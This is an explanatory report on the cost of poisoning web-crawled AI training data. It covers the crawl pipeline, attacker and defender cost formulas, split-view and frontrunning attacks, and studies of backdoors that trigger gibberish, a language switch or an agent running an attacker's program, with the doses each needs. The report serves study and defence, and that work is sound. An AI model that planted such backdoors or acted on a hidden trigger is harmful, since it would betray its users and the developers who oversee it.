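# The Economics of Attacking and Defending Web-Crawled Training Data

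## How does a web page become training data, and where can it be tampered with?

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, called its training corpus. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the biggest corpora contain trillions. Most of the text comes from the open web, usually through Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes a copy of a large part of the web for anyone to use. Image models learn in much the same way from pictures and captions found online.

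Anyone can publish text on the web that a model may later learn from. Data poisoning is the deliberate use of this to change how a trained model behaves. A poisoned document might be a car review page on which a stranger has planted a comment. Some attackers want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might answer normally until a question contains a certain odd phrase, and then produce gibberish. Others aim for belief manipulation, which needs no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that praised one company over a rival (Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault). On average, the models shifted towards the praised company whenever the comparison came up.

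The poison rate is the share of a corpus that is poisoned, and it depends on whether one counts tokens or documents. The planted texts Graf and colleagues used averaged 37.5 words. Adding one of that length to the end of a 2,000-word article makes the whole page a poisoned document, though under 2% of its words are poison.

### The pipeline

A hobbyist who runs a bicycle repair guide with a comment box decides what the page says, whether strangers may comment, and whether to ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. An outsider can post a comment, or buy the web address if the hobbyist lets it lapse. If the page were a wiki, the outsider could also edit the text itself. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. The share where an attacker could post comments is probably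 smaller, since some of those sites will have defences against bots that do not show in the stored page.

A crawler then has to fetch the page, and it may not. Common Crawl's August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, and about 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to Common Crawl (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). The crawler builds each month's list from its earlier records and ranks candidates by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. It also limits how much it takes from any one host. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. This also applies to poisoned pages. Outsiders cannot set the crawler's rules, but they can try to gather links, as search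 spammers have done for decades to win search rankings. Common Crawl offers site owners a free guide to staying visible in the crawl. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, and an attacker can only guess how those choose pages.

The crawler stores HTML, the page's underlying code, with menus and scripts mixed in. The corpus developer then chooses a program to extract the readable text. This step alone can determine whether some attacks work. Common Crawl keeps the page as the server first sends it, before any scripts run, so advertisements that load afterwards never appear, but comments usually do. Graf and colleagues replaced text in the comments of stored pages with their own, working offline to avoid touching live sites, and 71.9% of the inserted text survived extraction.

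Filtering comes next and removes most of the crawled documents. The best-documented case is Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, then pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, which removes identical and nearly identical documents, cut the number to 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original total.

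A classifier then scores the quality of the remaining text by how closely it resembles a set of good examples. For Dolma 3, these examples include WildChat, a collection of a million logged conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, so the filter itself is trained partly on strangers' text. Only the developer can change the filters, but outsiders can study them if the developer publishes them, as the Olmo team does. The filters check for bad writing, not false claims, so a well-written lie should score about as well as the truth. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference they did not consider significant.

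Next the developer mixes the web text with other sources such as code, academic papers and Wikipedia, and repeats some of the text. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and quality, threw away the lowest tiers and repeated the best up to seven times. A poisoned page that lands in the top tier can therefore appear in the training data several times.

Wikipedia is a small part of the training mixture, though it gets a lot of attention in work on poisoning. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in the Dolma 3 pool, or 0.067%. In the final training mix, they make up about 0.11% of documents and 0.04% of tokens, while Common Crawl supplies 76% of tokens.

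| Corpus | Starting material | After processing |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (2024) | 96 Common Crawl releases | 15 trillion tokens |
| DCLM (2024) | 200 billion documents, 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion tokens |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | 252.6 billion web documents, plus other sources | Pool: 9.31 trillion tokens, 9.97 billion documents. Training mix: 5.93 trillion tokens, 3.87 billion documents |

The FineWeb figures come from *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), and the DCLM figures come from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). FineWeb has since passed 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Token counts vary slightly because each model family splits words differently. For example, *SwaFlow* (2026), which trains new models on the Dolma 3 mix, counts 6.35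 trillion tokens where the Olmo team counts 5.93 trillion.

Pretraining, the long first stage of learning, runs through this mix roughly once. Olmo 3 then has a shorter stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material, where outsiders' text has more influence. Of those tokens, 5.9% are quiz questions that another model wrote from Reddit threads, and 3% are questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages. This kind of rewriting can filter out some poison. When Graf and colleagues put poisoned text through a rewriting step, the cruder kind, meant to make a model produce nonsense, lost its effect, but about two-thirds of the belief-manipulation claims kept their meaning.

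The last stage is post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant using example conversations and rewards for good answers. The developer chooses the examples, so an outsider's best chance of tampering with them is at a company that trains on its users' chats. Post-training can also weaken the effect of data poisoned earlier. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% of its tokens poisoned, the planted text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points. Instruction tuning on clean data cut that increase to 2.6 points. However, the model is still very small, and the test covers belief manipulation, not backdoors.

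This detail is available because a few groups publish their data and methods. Outsiders cannot trace the process this way for most commercial models. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that even the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, who release their models' weights, keep the training sets private. European Union rules now require a public summary of training data, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template asks for the names of crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of scraped domains. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, checked the summaries in August 2026 and reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to target a model's training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether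 tampered pages got in.

### Lists of addresses and stored copies

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways that publishers distribute datasets, and the choice between them largely determines which attack works.

An index-only dataset is a list of web addresses, typically of images, each with a caption. Anyone who wants to train on it must download every item again. Publishers release data this way because of storage, copyright and privacy; the five billion images listed in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes. Users may download an item months or years after the publisher looked at it, and by then someone else may control the address. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys a lapsed domain on the list and serves different images from it. Carlini and colleagues found that this could be done to 0.01% of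 a large image dataset for $60. The attacker does not need to time the attack, since every download after the purchase gets the new content. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the list. The attack fails if the publisher includes a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes when the file does) and users check it.

Snapshots, such as Wikipedia's periodic dumps, Common Crawl's releases, FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3, contain the content itself, so buying a domain after the content has been copied doesn't change the snapshot. The attacker has to tamper with a page before it is copied and, on a well-moderated site, just before. Wikipedia's volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average. If a snapshot copies an article at time t and moderators need a time Δ to notice a bad edit, the attacker must make the edit between t − Δ and t. An edit made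 at a random time will almost always miss that window, but Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's dumps went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out t to the minute. In this attack, called frontrunning poisoning, the snapshot still contains the bad edit even if moderators revert it soon afterwards.

Dolma 3 uses a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, and *SwaFlow* shows researchers still training on that copy in November 2026. Edits made after the copy was taken cannot reach those models, but any malicious edit it captured would still be in their training data.

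The bicycle guide falls somewhere in between. If Common Crawl copies it, it will do so at some point in a window of about two weeks (7 to 20 August for the August 2026 release). A planted comment that nobody moderates can stay there until the crawler comes, and it may be copied again in later months. The attacker doesn't need to buy anything or time the comment well, but does need to make many attempts, because most will fail somewhere along the pipeline.

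### Counting the cost

One formula covers all of these attacks:

Attacker's cost = F + (n/p) × c

F is the fixed cost, such as that of writing software or preparing text, and c is the cost of one attempt. The attacker needs n poisoned documents in the final corpus. Each attempt has probability p, the inclusion probability, of getting a document into that corpus, so getting n documents in takes n/p attempts on average.

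For comments, Graf and colleagues estimate p at 0.13% by multiplying three rates: 3.4% of pages have comments, 71.9% of planted comments survive extraction, and 5.5% of those survive filtering. If n is 250, which earlier research found sufficient to plant a backdoor, the attacker has to try about 190,000 pages. This counts every page visited as an attempt, even if it has no comments. An attacker who already knows which pages accept comments has a p of about 4% and needs some 6,300 posts. Both calculations describe the same campaign, but c must be the cost of visiting a page in the first and of posting a comment in the second.

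The formula gives an average, so an attacker needs a margin of safety. If attempts succeed or fail independently, that margin is small, and aiming for an expected 277 documents gives about a 95% chance of at least 250. But independence is doubtful, because a single new blocklist entry can wipe out every attempt on a site.

It is also easy to mistake p for a poison rate. Graf and colleagues observe that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. This comparison is rougher than it looks, because the first figure is a chance per crawled page before filtering and the second is a share of what was left afterwards. It also compares short comments with whole articles.

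The defender's side has more terms:

Defender's cost = (k × T) + V + G + H

Here k is the cost of processing one token and T is the number of tokens in the corpus. V is the value of good data lost by mistake, G is the fixed cost of building the defence, and H is the expected harm from poison that gets through.

T depends on where in the pipeline the defender runs the check. At a hypothetical price of $1 per billion tokens, checking DCLM's raw pool would cost $240,000, and checking the finished corpus would cost $3,800. The defender's processing cost rises as corpora grow, but the attacker's cost formula doesn't include T, so the attacker's cost need not rise if n stays the same.

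V depends on which text the filter wrongly removes. Removing 1% of the Dolma 3 mix by mistake loses 59 billion tokens. Developers already choose to discard far more ordinary web text than that, but losing 1% of the pages they think worth repeating seven times would do more harm.

FineWeb gives a sense of the scale of G. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 test models to choose its filters and deduplication settings, which took an estimated 80,000 hours on H100 chips. At Ettinger and colleagues' rate of $2 an hour, that comes to $160,000, none of which was spent looking for poison.

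H is the hardest to estimate. It is the chance that poison survives multiplied by the damage it does, which includes the cost of retraining. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million at the same hourly rate, and its developers might have to spend that again if they discovered a backdoor late. The damage also includes harm to the model's users, which could be anything from trivial to very large. FineWeb and DCLM chose their filters by how well the resulting models scored on benchmarks, and a backdoor that nobody triggers during testing doesn't lower those scores.

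## How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

In the attacker's cost formula, n is the number of poisoned documents that have to reach the final corpus. Researchers used to think of it as a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make attacks more expensive as developers collect more data. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, a bigger crawl doesn't raise the cost and provides more places to plant text.

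### The percentage assumption

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison models during pretraining and test whether the effect survived post-training. Their models had 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from an older version of the Dolma corpus, and 0.1% of those tokens were poison.

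"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested four attacks. Three were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in a prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth manipulated the model's beliefs, such as by making it prefer one brand of printer. After post-training, the gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts. The prompt-leaking backdoor and the shifted beliefs also survived, but safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests. Because pretraining is expensive, the paper tested smaller amounts of poisoned data only for the gibberish backdoor, which clearly worked when at least 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

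These results, read as percentages of the training data, made large models look fairly safe. 0.1% of the Dolma 3 training mix is 5.9 billion tokens, which is 3.5 million documents even if each one is a long 1,680 tokens. Because a comment has a 0.13% probability of being included, the attacker would have to try commenting on 2.7 billion pages, more than Common Crawl's August 2026 release contains. A dose of 0.001% would still take about 27 million pages.

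Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of the older corpus, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of it and an attacker could tamper with a fair part of Wikipedia. But Wikipedia makes up well under 0.1% of the Dolma 3 mix, so rewriting every article would no longer be enough.

The experiment also couldn't show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned tokens or on their number, because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens.

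### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) filled that gap in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training larger models on more data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that number of tokens. For each setup, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

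The attack was again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

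The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than twenty times smaller.

Measured in tokens, this agrees with the earlier work. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with one million poisoned tokens, and the smallest amount they tried was 100,000. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 and failed with about 168,000. Both results are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens for this backdoor, although one team tested the backdoor after post-training and the other before.

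Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from stored checkpoints. Four batches of pure poison, or about 4,100 passages, were enough whether the model had already been trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. Poison was less efficient in these experiments when many poisoned passages shared a batch, possibly because the model has to be trained on poison in a certain number of separate steps. The difference between 4,100 and 250 therefore doesn't show that switching language is sixteen times harder.

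Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the language switch, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The team fitted an equation to these runs in which the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a dataset a hundred times larger requires about five more poisoned examples. Their best-fitting equation for pretraining did not depend on dataset size. They warn that other equations could fit the same points, so these fits describe the range they tested but are a weak basis for predicting far beyond it.

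The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, n, also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the team raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, the number needed for the language switch fell from 90 to 20. A developer can therefore change n severalfold through ordinary choices made without poisoning in mind.

### Why clean text does not dilute the poison

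One reason, Souly and colleagues suggest, is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. Another is that models learn little about a trigger from clean text that never contains it. A trillion more tokens of news and recipes may contain no examples of normal behaviour after the trigger.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where clean data even strengthens a backdoor. The researchers told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for prompts containing one particular first name. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of prompts with the name in German, and none of those without it.

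Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the model can't tell which one goes with German, and training tends to favour the task. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task, which leaves the name. The effect needs clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones, and still needs a minimum number of poisoned ones.

Whatever help trigger-free text gives a backdoor attack probably doesn't lower the figure of 250 documents, since a web corpus is already full of such text and the pretraining experiments include its effect. It matters more to a defender who tests a suspicious batch of documents by training a small model on that batch alone, because the test may find no backdoor even if the same documents would plant one in a model trained on the full corpus.

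Training on clean data after the poison can also weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, the language switch slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. It almost disappeared when Souly and colleagues trained the model on up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. The defender had an advantage in that test, since a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

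### Documents or tokens?

The formula uses the number of documents, but the documents in this experiment were much longer than comments. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged around 50. If the attack's success depends on the number of documents, 250 comments might be enough, and the earlier estimate of 190,000 attempts stands. If it depends on the number of tokens, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments and 6.5 million attempts.

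None of these experiments varied the length of the poisoned documents while keeping their number fixed. If a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poison, documents are the better unit to count. The token totals above suggest counting tokens instead, because the poisoned texts in Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiment were short, so a million tokens of them must have been thousands of documents. Developers also repeat pages they rate highly, and it is unclear whether seven copies of one page work as well as seven different pages.

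### Making an agent run a command

Gibberish is easy to teach but of limited use to an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a much more harmful behavior, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer) downloads and runs an attacker's program whenever the trigger appears. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb and poisoned 0.1% of it, roughly 500,000 short documents. They then turned each model into an agent with clean example conversations, training on human preferences, and practice on command-line tasks.

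The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was file paths containing a certain company's name, which appear on the target's machines without the attacker's help.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least one hit in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
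|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues let the agent answer each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times. The headline figures of 92.7% and 10.5% are the shares of prompts for which the malicious command appeared at least once. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker has to succeed only once. That is reasonable for a popular agent, but the single-try rate is the relevant one for someone who triggers the backdoor once.

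The two measures together also show that the hits cluster on a small share of prompts. If every rare-trigger prompt had the same 1.8% chance of a hit on each try, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one within 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Across three runs each, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model with the rare trigger.

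The documents' wording mattered more than size or trigger. The figures above come from documents that state the rule in plain prose, as if describing how some software works. When the planted documents were example conversations instead, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time on the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Post-training may overwrite imitated conversations fairly easily but leave stated facts intact.

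In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned under 0.005% of training tokens and taught their models a secret response that appears nowhere in the corpus, including the planted text. They meant the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone had trained on their data, but it would also defeat a filter that searches for the harmful output itself.

Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005% of tokens, or 2,500 documents, for the largest model and the rare trigger. The agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and never on the same tasks without the trigger. On a single try the rate was 0.07%. Since 50,000 documents gave only 0.8%, these small numbers are mostly noise, and each amount of poison was tested in just one run. The team also tried 250 documents with both triggers on the two smaller models and with the ordinary trigger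 on the largest. All five setups gave 0%.

Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that 250 documents are enough. The documents here were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them hold about an eighth as many tokens as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. The agents also went through full post-training, and running a particular command is a more precise behaviour than producing nonsense. The safest conclusion is that 250 documents are enough for one simple backdoor, and that a useful one takes more.

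At the inclusion probability for comments, an attacker would need about 1.9 million attempts to get 2,500 poisoned documents included. Including the 500,000 documents used in the headline results would take about 385 million attempts, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of pages in a Common Crawl release.

These runs don't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack's success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. These results fit neither explanation, and with only one run per model, the differences may be due to chance.

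### Changing what a model prefers

Belief manipulation seems to be the goal most likely to require poisoning a percentage of the training data, because no trigger sets the poison apart and a bigger corpus contains more honest comparisons of Boeing and Airbus to compete with it. Graf and colleagues tested five model sizes from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens and measured how much more often a model preferred the company favoured by the poison than an unpoisoned model of the same size did.

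With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, models of every size shifted by about 19 to 21 percentage points before post-training. With 0.001% poisoned, the shift grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models were also trained on more text, so at 0.001% the largest received twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. That difference may explain the trend, even if larger models are no more susceptible.

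Converting the percentages into token counts removes most of that difference. The table pairs models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens, even though their poisoning rates differ by a factor of ten.

| Poisoned tokens, approximately | Model size and poison rate | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
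| 280,000 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |

Before post-training, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift fairly well, and knowing their percentage improves the prediction little. So the fixed-number rule seems to hold for beliefs too, at least up to the 52 billion tokens that the largest of these models was trained on.

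After post-training, larger model size works strongly against the attacker, because the smaller model in every pair keeps more of the planted preference. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Each score rests on only 20 held-out comparisons per pair of companies, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the decline with size appears at the higher poison rates and in all three writing styles tested.

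### Do larger models resist poisoning or not?

Hu and colleagues found that poisoning persisted most in the largest agents after post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues found that it persisted less in larger models. Hu and colleagues' generous 32-try measure can't explain the difference, because their single-try rates also rise with size. The amount of poison can't explain it either, because Hu and colleagues' agents all trained on the same amount, while Graf and colleagues' larger models trained on more than their smaller ones.

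Length of training is a more likely explanation. Every agent was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. The small agents may have resisted because they had more clean training for their size. One run of the 1.7-billion-parameter agent on a shorter corpus fits this idea. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents, a tenth of the usual number, it reached 20.8%, while the three runs on the full corpus averaged 4.0%. However, the smallest agent reached only 0.6% with 50,000 documents on its own shorter corpus, and Souly and colleagues saw no benefit to the defender when they doubled the training of their small models.

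The trigger probably explains more. Post-training removes a planted behaviour most reliably when it contains examples of the opposite behaviour. Safety training, which consists of refusals, erased the backdoor for harmful requests, and training on English answers to German questions erased the language switch. The agents' post-training taught them to use a command line but contained nothing about the trigger, so it did not train them out of the rule. A preference for Boeing has no trigger, so any training that changes how a model answers ordinary questions may disturb it. However, the belief manipulation of Zhang and colleagues survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which weakens this explanation.

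The variety of the planted text may also matter. The agents' poison covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts in each experiment to reach the required dose. At a dose of 0.1%, their largest model must have trained on each text about 26,000 times, and their smallest about 1,300 times. A model may memorise text repeated this often without adopting the opinion in it, and larger models memorise more easily.

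A team could test this by planting both kinds of poison in the same models and giving them the same post-training. Until someone does, it is safer to claim that larger models are more vulnerable to some backdoors than to claim that they are more vulnerable to poisoning in general.

### Tests on models above 13 billion parameters

The largest models in these pretraining experiments have 13 billion parameters. Tests on bigger models use fine-tuning, which takes far less compute. The most extensive of these, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples trained the models to help with harmful requests, to show political bias, or to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year.

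Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias. Insecure code, the only backdoor of the three, showed the same trend, but that result could be due to chance. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, perhaps because its small version was unusually easy to poison.

This work extends an older result. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues reported that 100 poisoned examples misled a model with 3 billion parameters more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in a second experiment in that paper, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the hardest to disrupt.

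These tests bear only indirectly on web poisoning. Bowen and colleagues' lowest poison rate, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the rate at which 250 documents worked in the 13-billion-parameter model. The poison also came at the very end of training, so no later clean data could weaken its effect. And since every model was trained on the same number of poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size, the results show how model size affects learning but can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their percentage.

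### When the percentage does matter

An attacker might simply want to make a model worse at everything. For this goal, it is the percentage that counts. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text with a share ε of corrupted tokens, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage Δ, meaning the relative increase in perplexity, roughly followed a power law:

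Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are fitted to the data, and both vary with model size and training length. Since ε is a share of the corpus, an attacker who wants the same damage in a corpus ten times larger needs about ten times as much poisoned data.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades as the poisoned share of the data shrinks. Halder and colleagues prove that a should be 2 in a smooth model of learning. Training on clean text brings a model to a minimum of its error curve, where the curve is flat, so a small push from the poison barely raises the error. Cutting the poison tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. However, the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which a smooth model of learning can't produce.

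Such exponents arise in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. To keep poison out, the learner has to limit the influence of extreme examples, which loses some real information. If q describes how rare the extremes are, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when data and model grow together, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful relative to the model. With q = 3, cutting the poison tenfold cuts the damage about 4 times in the first case and 22 times in the second. So a small amount of junk can do more harm than the smooth theory predicts, but the amount of poison still has to grow in proportion to the corpus.

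Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a percentage of the corpus therefore depends partly on the attacker's goal. A backdoor's trigger rarely appears in clean text, so adding more clean text hardly interferes with it. Junk affects the same predictions as the rest of the corpus, so more clean text dilutes its effect. In results so far, belief manipulation behaves more like a backdoor until post-training begins.

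### Doses by goal

| Attacker's goal | Dose in pretraining | Largest model tested | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on a trigger | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens (Souly and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | Survived in models up to 7 billion at about 1 million tokens (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Switching language on a trigger | About 4,100 passages in four batches (Souly and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Nearly gone after training against it |
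| Running a command on a trigger | About 500,000 documents for 10.5% or 92.7% success in 32 tries, depending on the trigger; 2,500 for 1.4% (Hu and colleagues) | 4 billion | Survived |
| Leaking the prompt on a trigger | 100 million tokens; no smaller dose tried (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion | Survived |
| Complying with harmful requests on a trigger | 100 million tokens were not enough (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion | Did not survive |
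| Favouring a company, no trigger | About 500,000 tokens for an 11-point shift (Graf and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | Shift fell to about 2 points |
| Lowering general quality | A percentage of the corpus, with no clear threshold (Halder and colleagues) | At least 774 million | Not tested |

None of the models in this table is as large as those that leading companies deploy. The biggest corpus in these experiments held 260 billion tokens, and the Dolma 3 mix is 23 times as large. Developers also now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. One pass over the Dolma 3 mix gives the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 about 185 tokens per parameter. The smallest agent and the smallest model that Zhang and colleagues trained each got about 166. That agent was the hardest of the three to poison, but the gibberish backdoor still worked in the other model. Another gap is that none of these teams included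 midtraining on selected text.

To find out how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a developer plant a few harmless backdoors in its own full-scale training run, using different amounts of poisoned data, and check which still work in the finished model.

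## What does it cost to attack through expired domains?

Split-view poisoning is the easiest attack to price because the attacker buys domains at listed prices and can see from the dataset exactly which images each one serves. In the attacker's formula, the cost of one attempt is the domain's price divided by the number of dataset images it serves. The inclusion probability is high when someone downloads the images without checking them.

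### How a domain changes hands

Website owners lease their domain names from companies called registrars and have to keep renewing the lease. If an owner stops paying for a name with an ending such as .com or .org, they usually have 30 to 45 days to renew it without a penalty and another 30 to redeem it. Five days after that, anyone can register it (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026, *Echoes of the Past*).

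Many owners miss these deadlines. Infoblox, a network security company, lists closed businesses, ignored renewal notices and departed staff among the causes. It says it lost one of its own domains this way, and the new owner wanted $40,000 to return it. Infoblox counted about 65,000 lapsed names re-registered per day in the first half of 2026, a rate of about 24 million a year. There were 386.9 million registered names in total at the end of 2025 (Verisign, *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 386.9 Million Domain Name Registrations*, 2026).

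Suppose the hobbyist with the bicycle guide once posted a photo of a chain, and an index-only dataset lists its address with the caption "bicycle chain". The hobbyist lets the domain lapse and a stranger buys it. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets whatever picture the stranger has put at that address, and a model trained on the download learns to connect that picture with the caption. The downloading program can't detect the change of owner, because the address is the same and the dataset doesn't record who owned the domain. Dataset publishers rarely update their lists.

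### Pricing the images

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They called a domain expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and buyable only if it was also on sale at a registrar that August. They left out names that squatters had already bought to resell, since buying from squatters is often slow and expensive. They worked out how many images an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. Later they added three datasets that came out in 2023.

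The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. They are rough, because the paper gives the buyable shares as rounded minimums.

| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Price per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF (2023) | 375 million | 0.14% | 0.01% | 37,500 | 2.7 cents |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (2023) | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,200 | 1.8 cents |
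| OBELISC (2023) | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,300 | 2.8 cents |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.32 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 0.4 cents |
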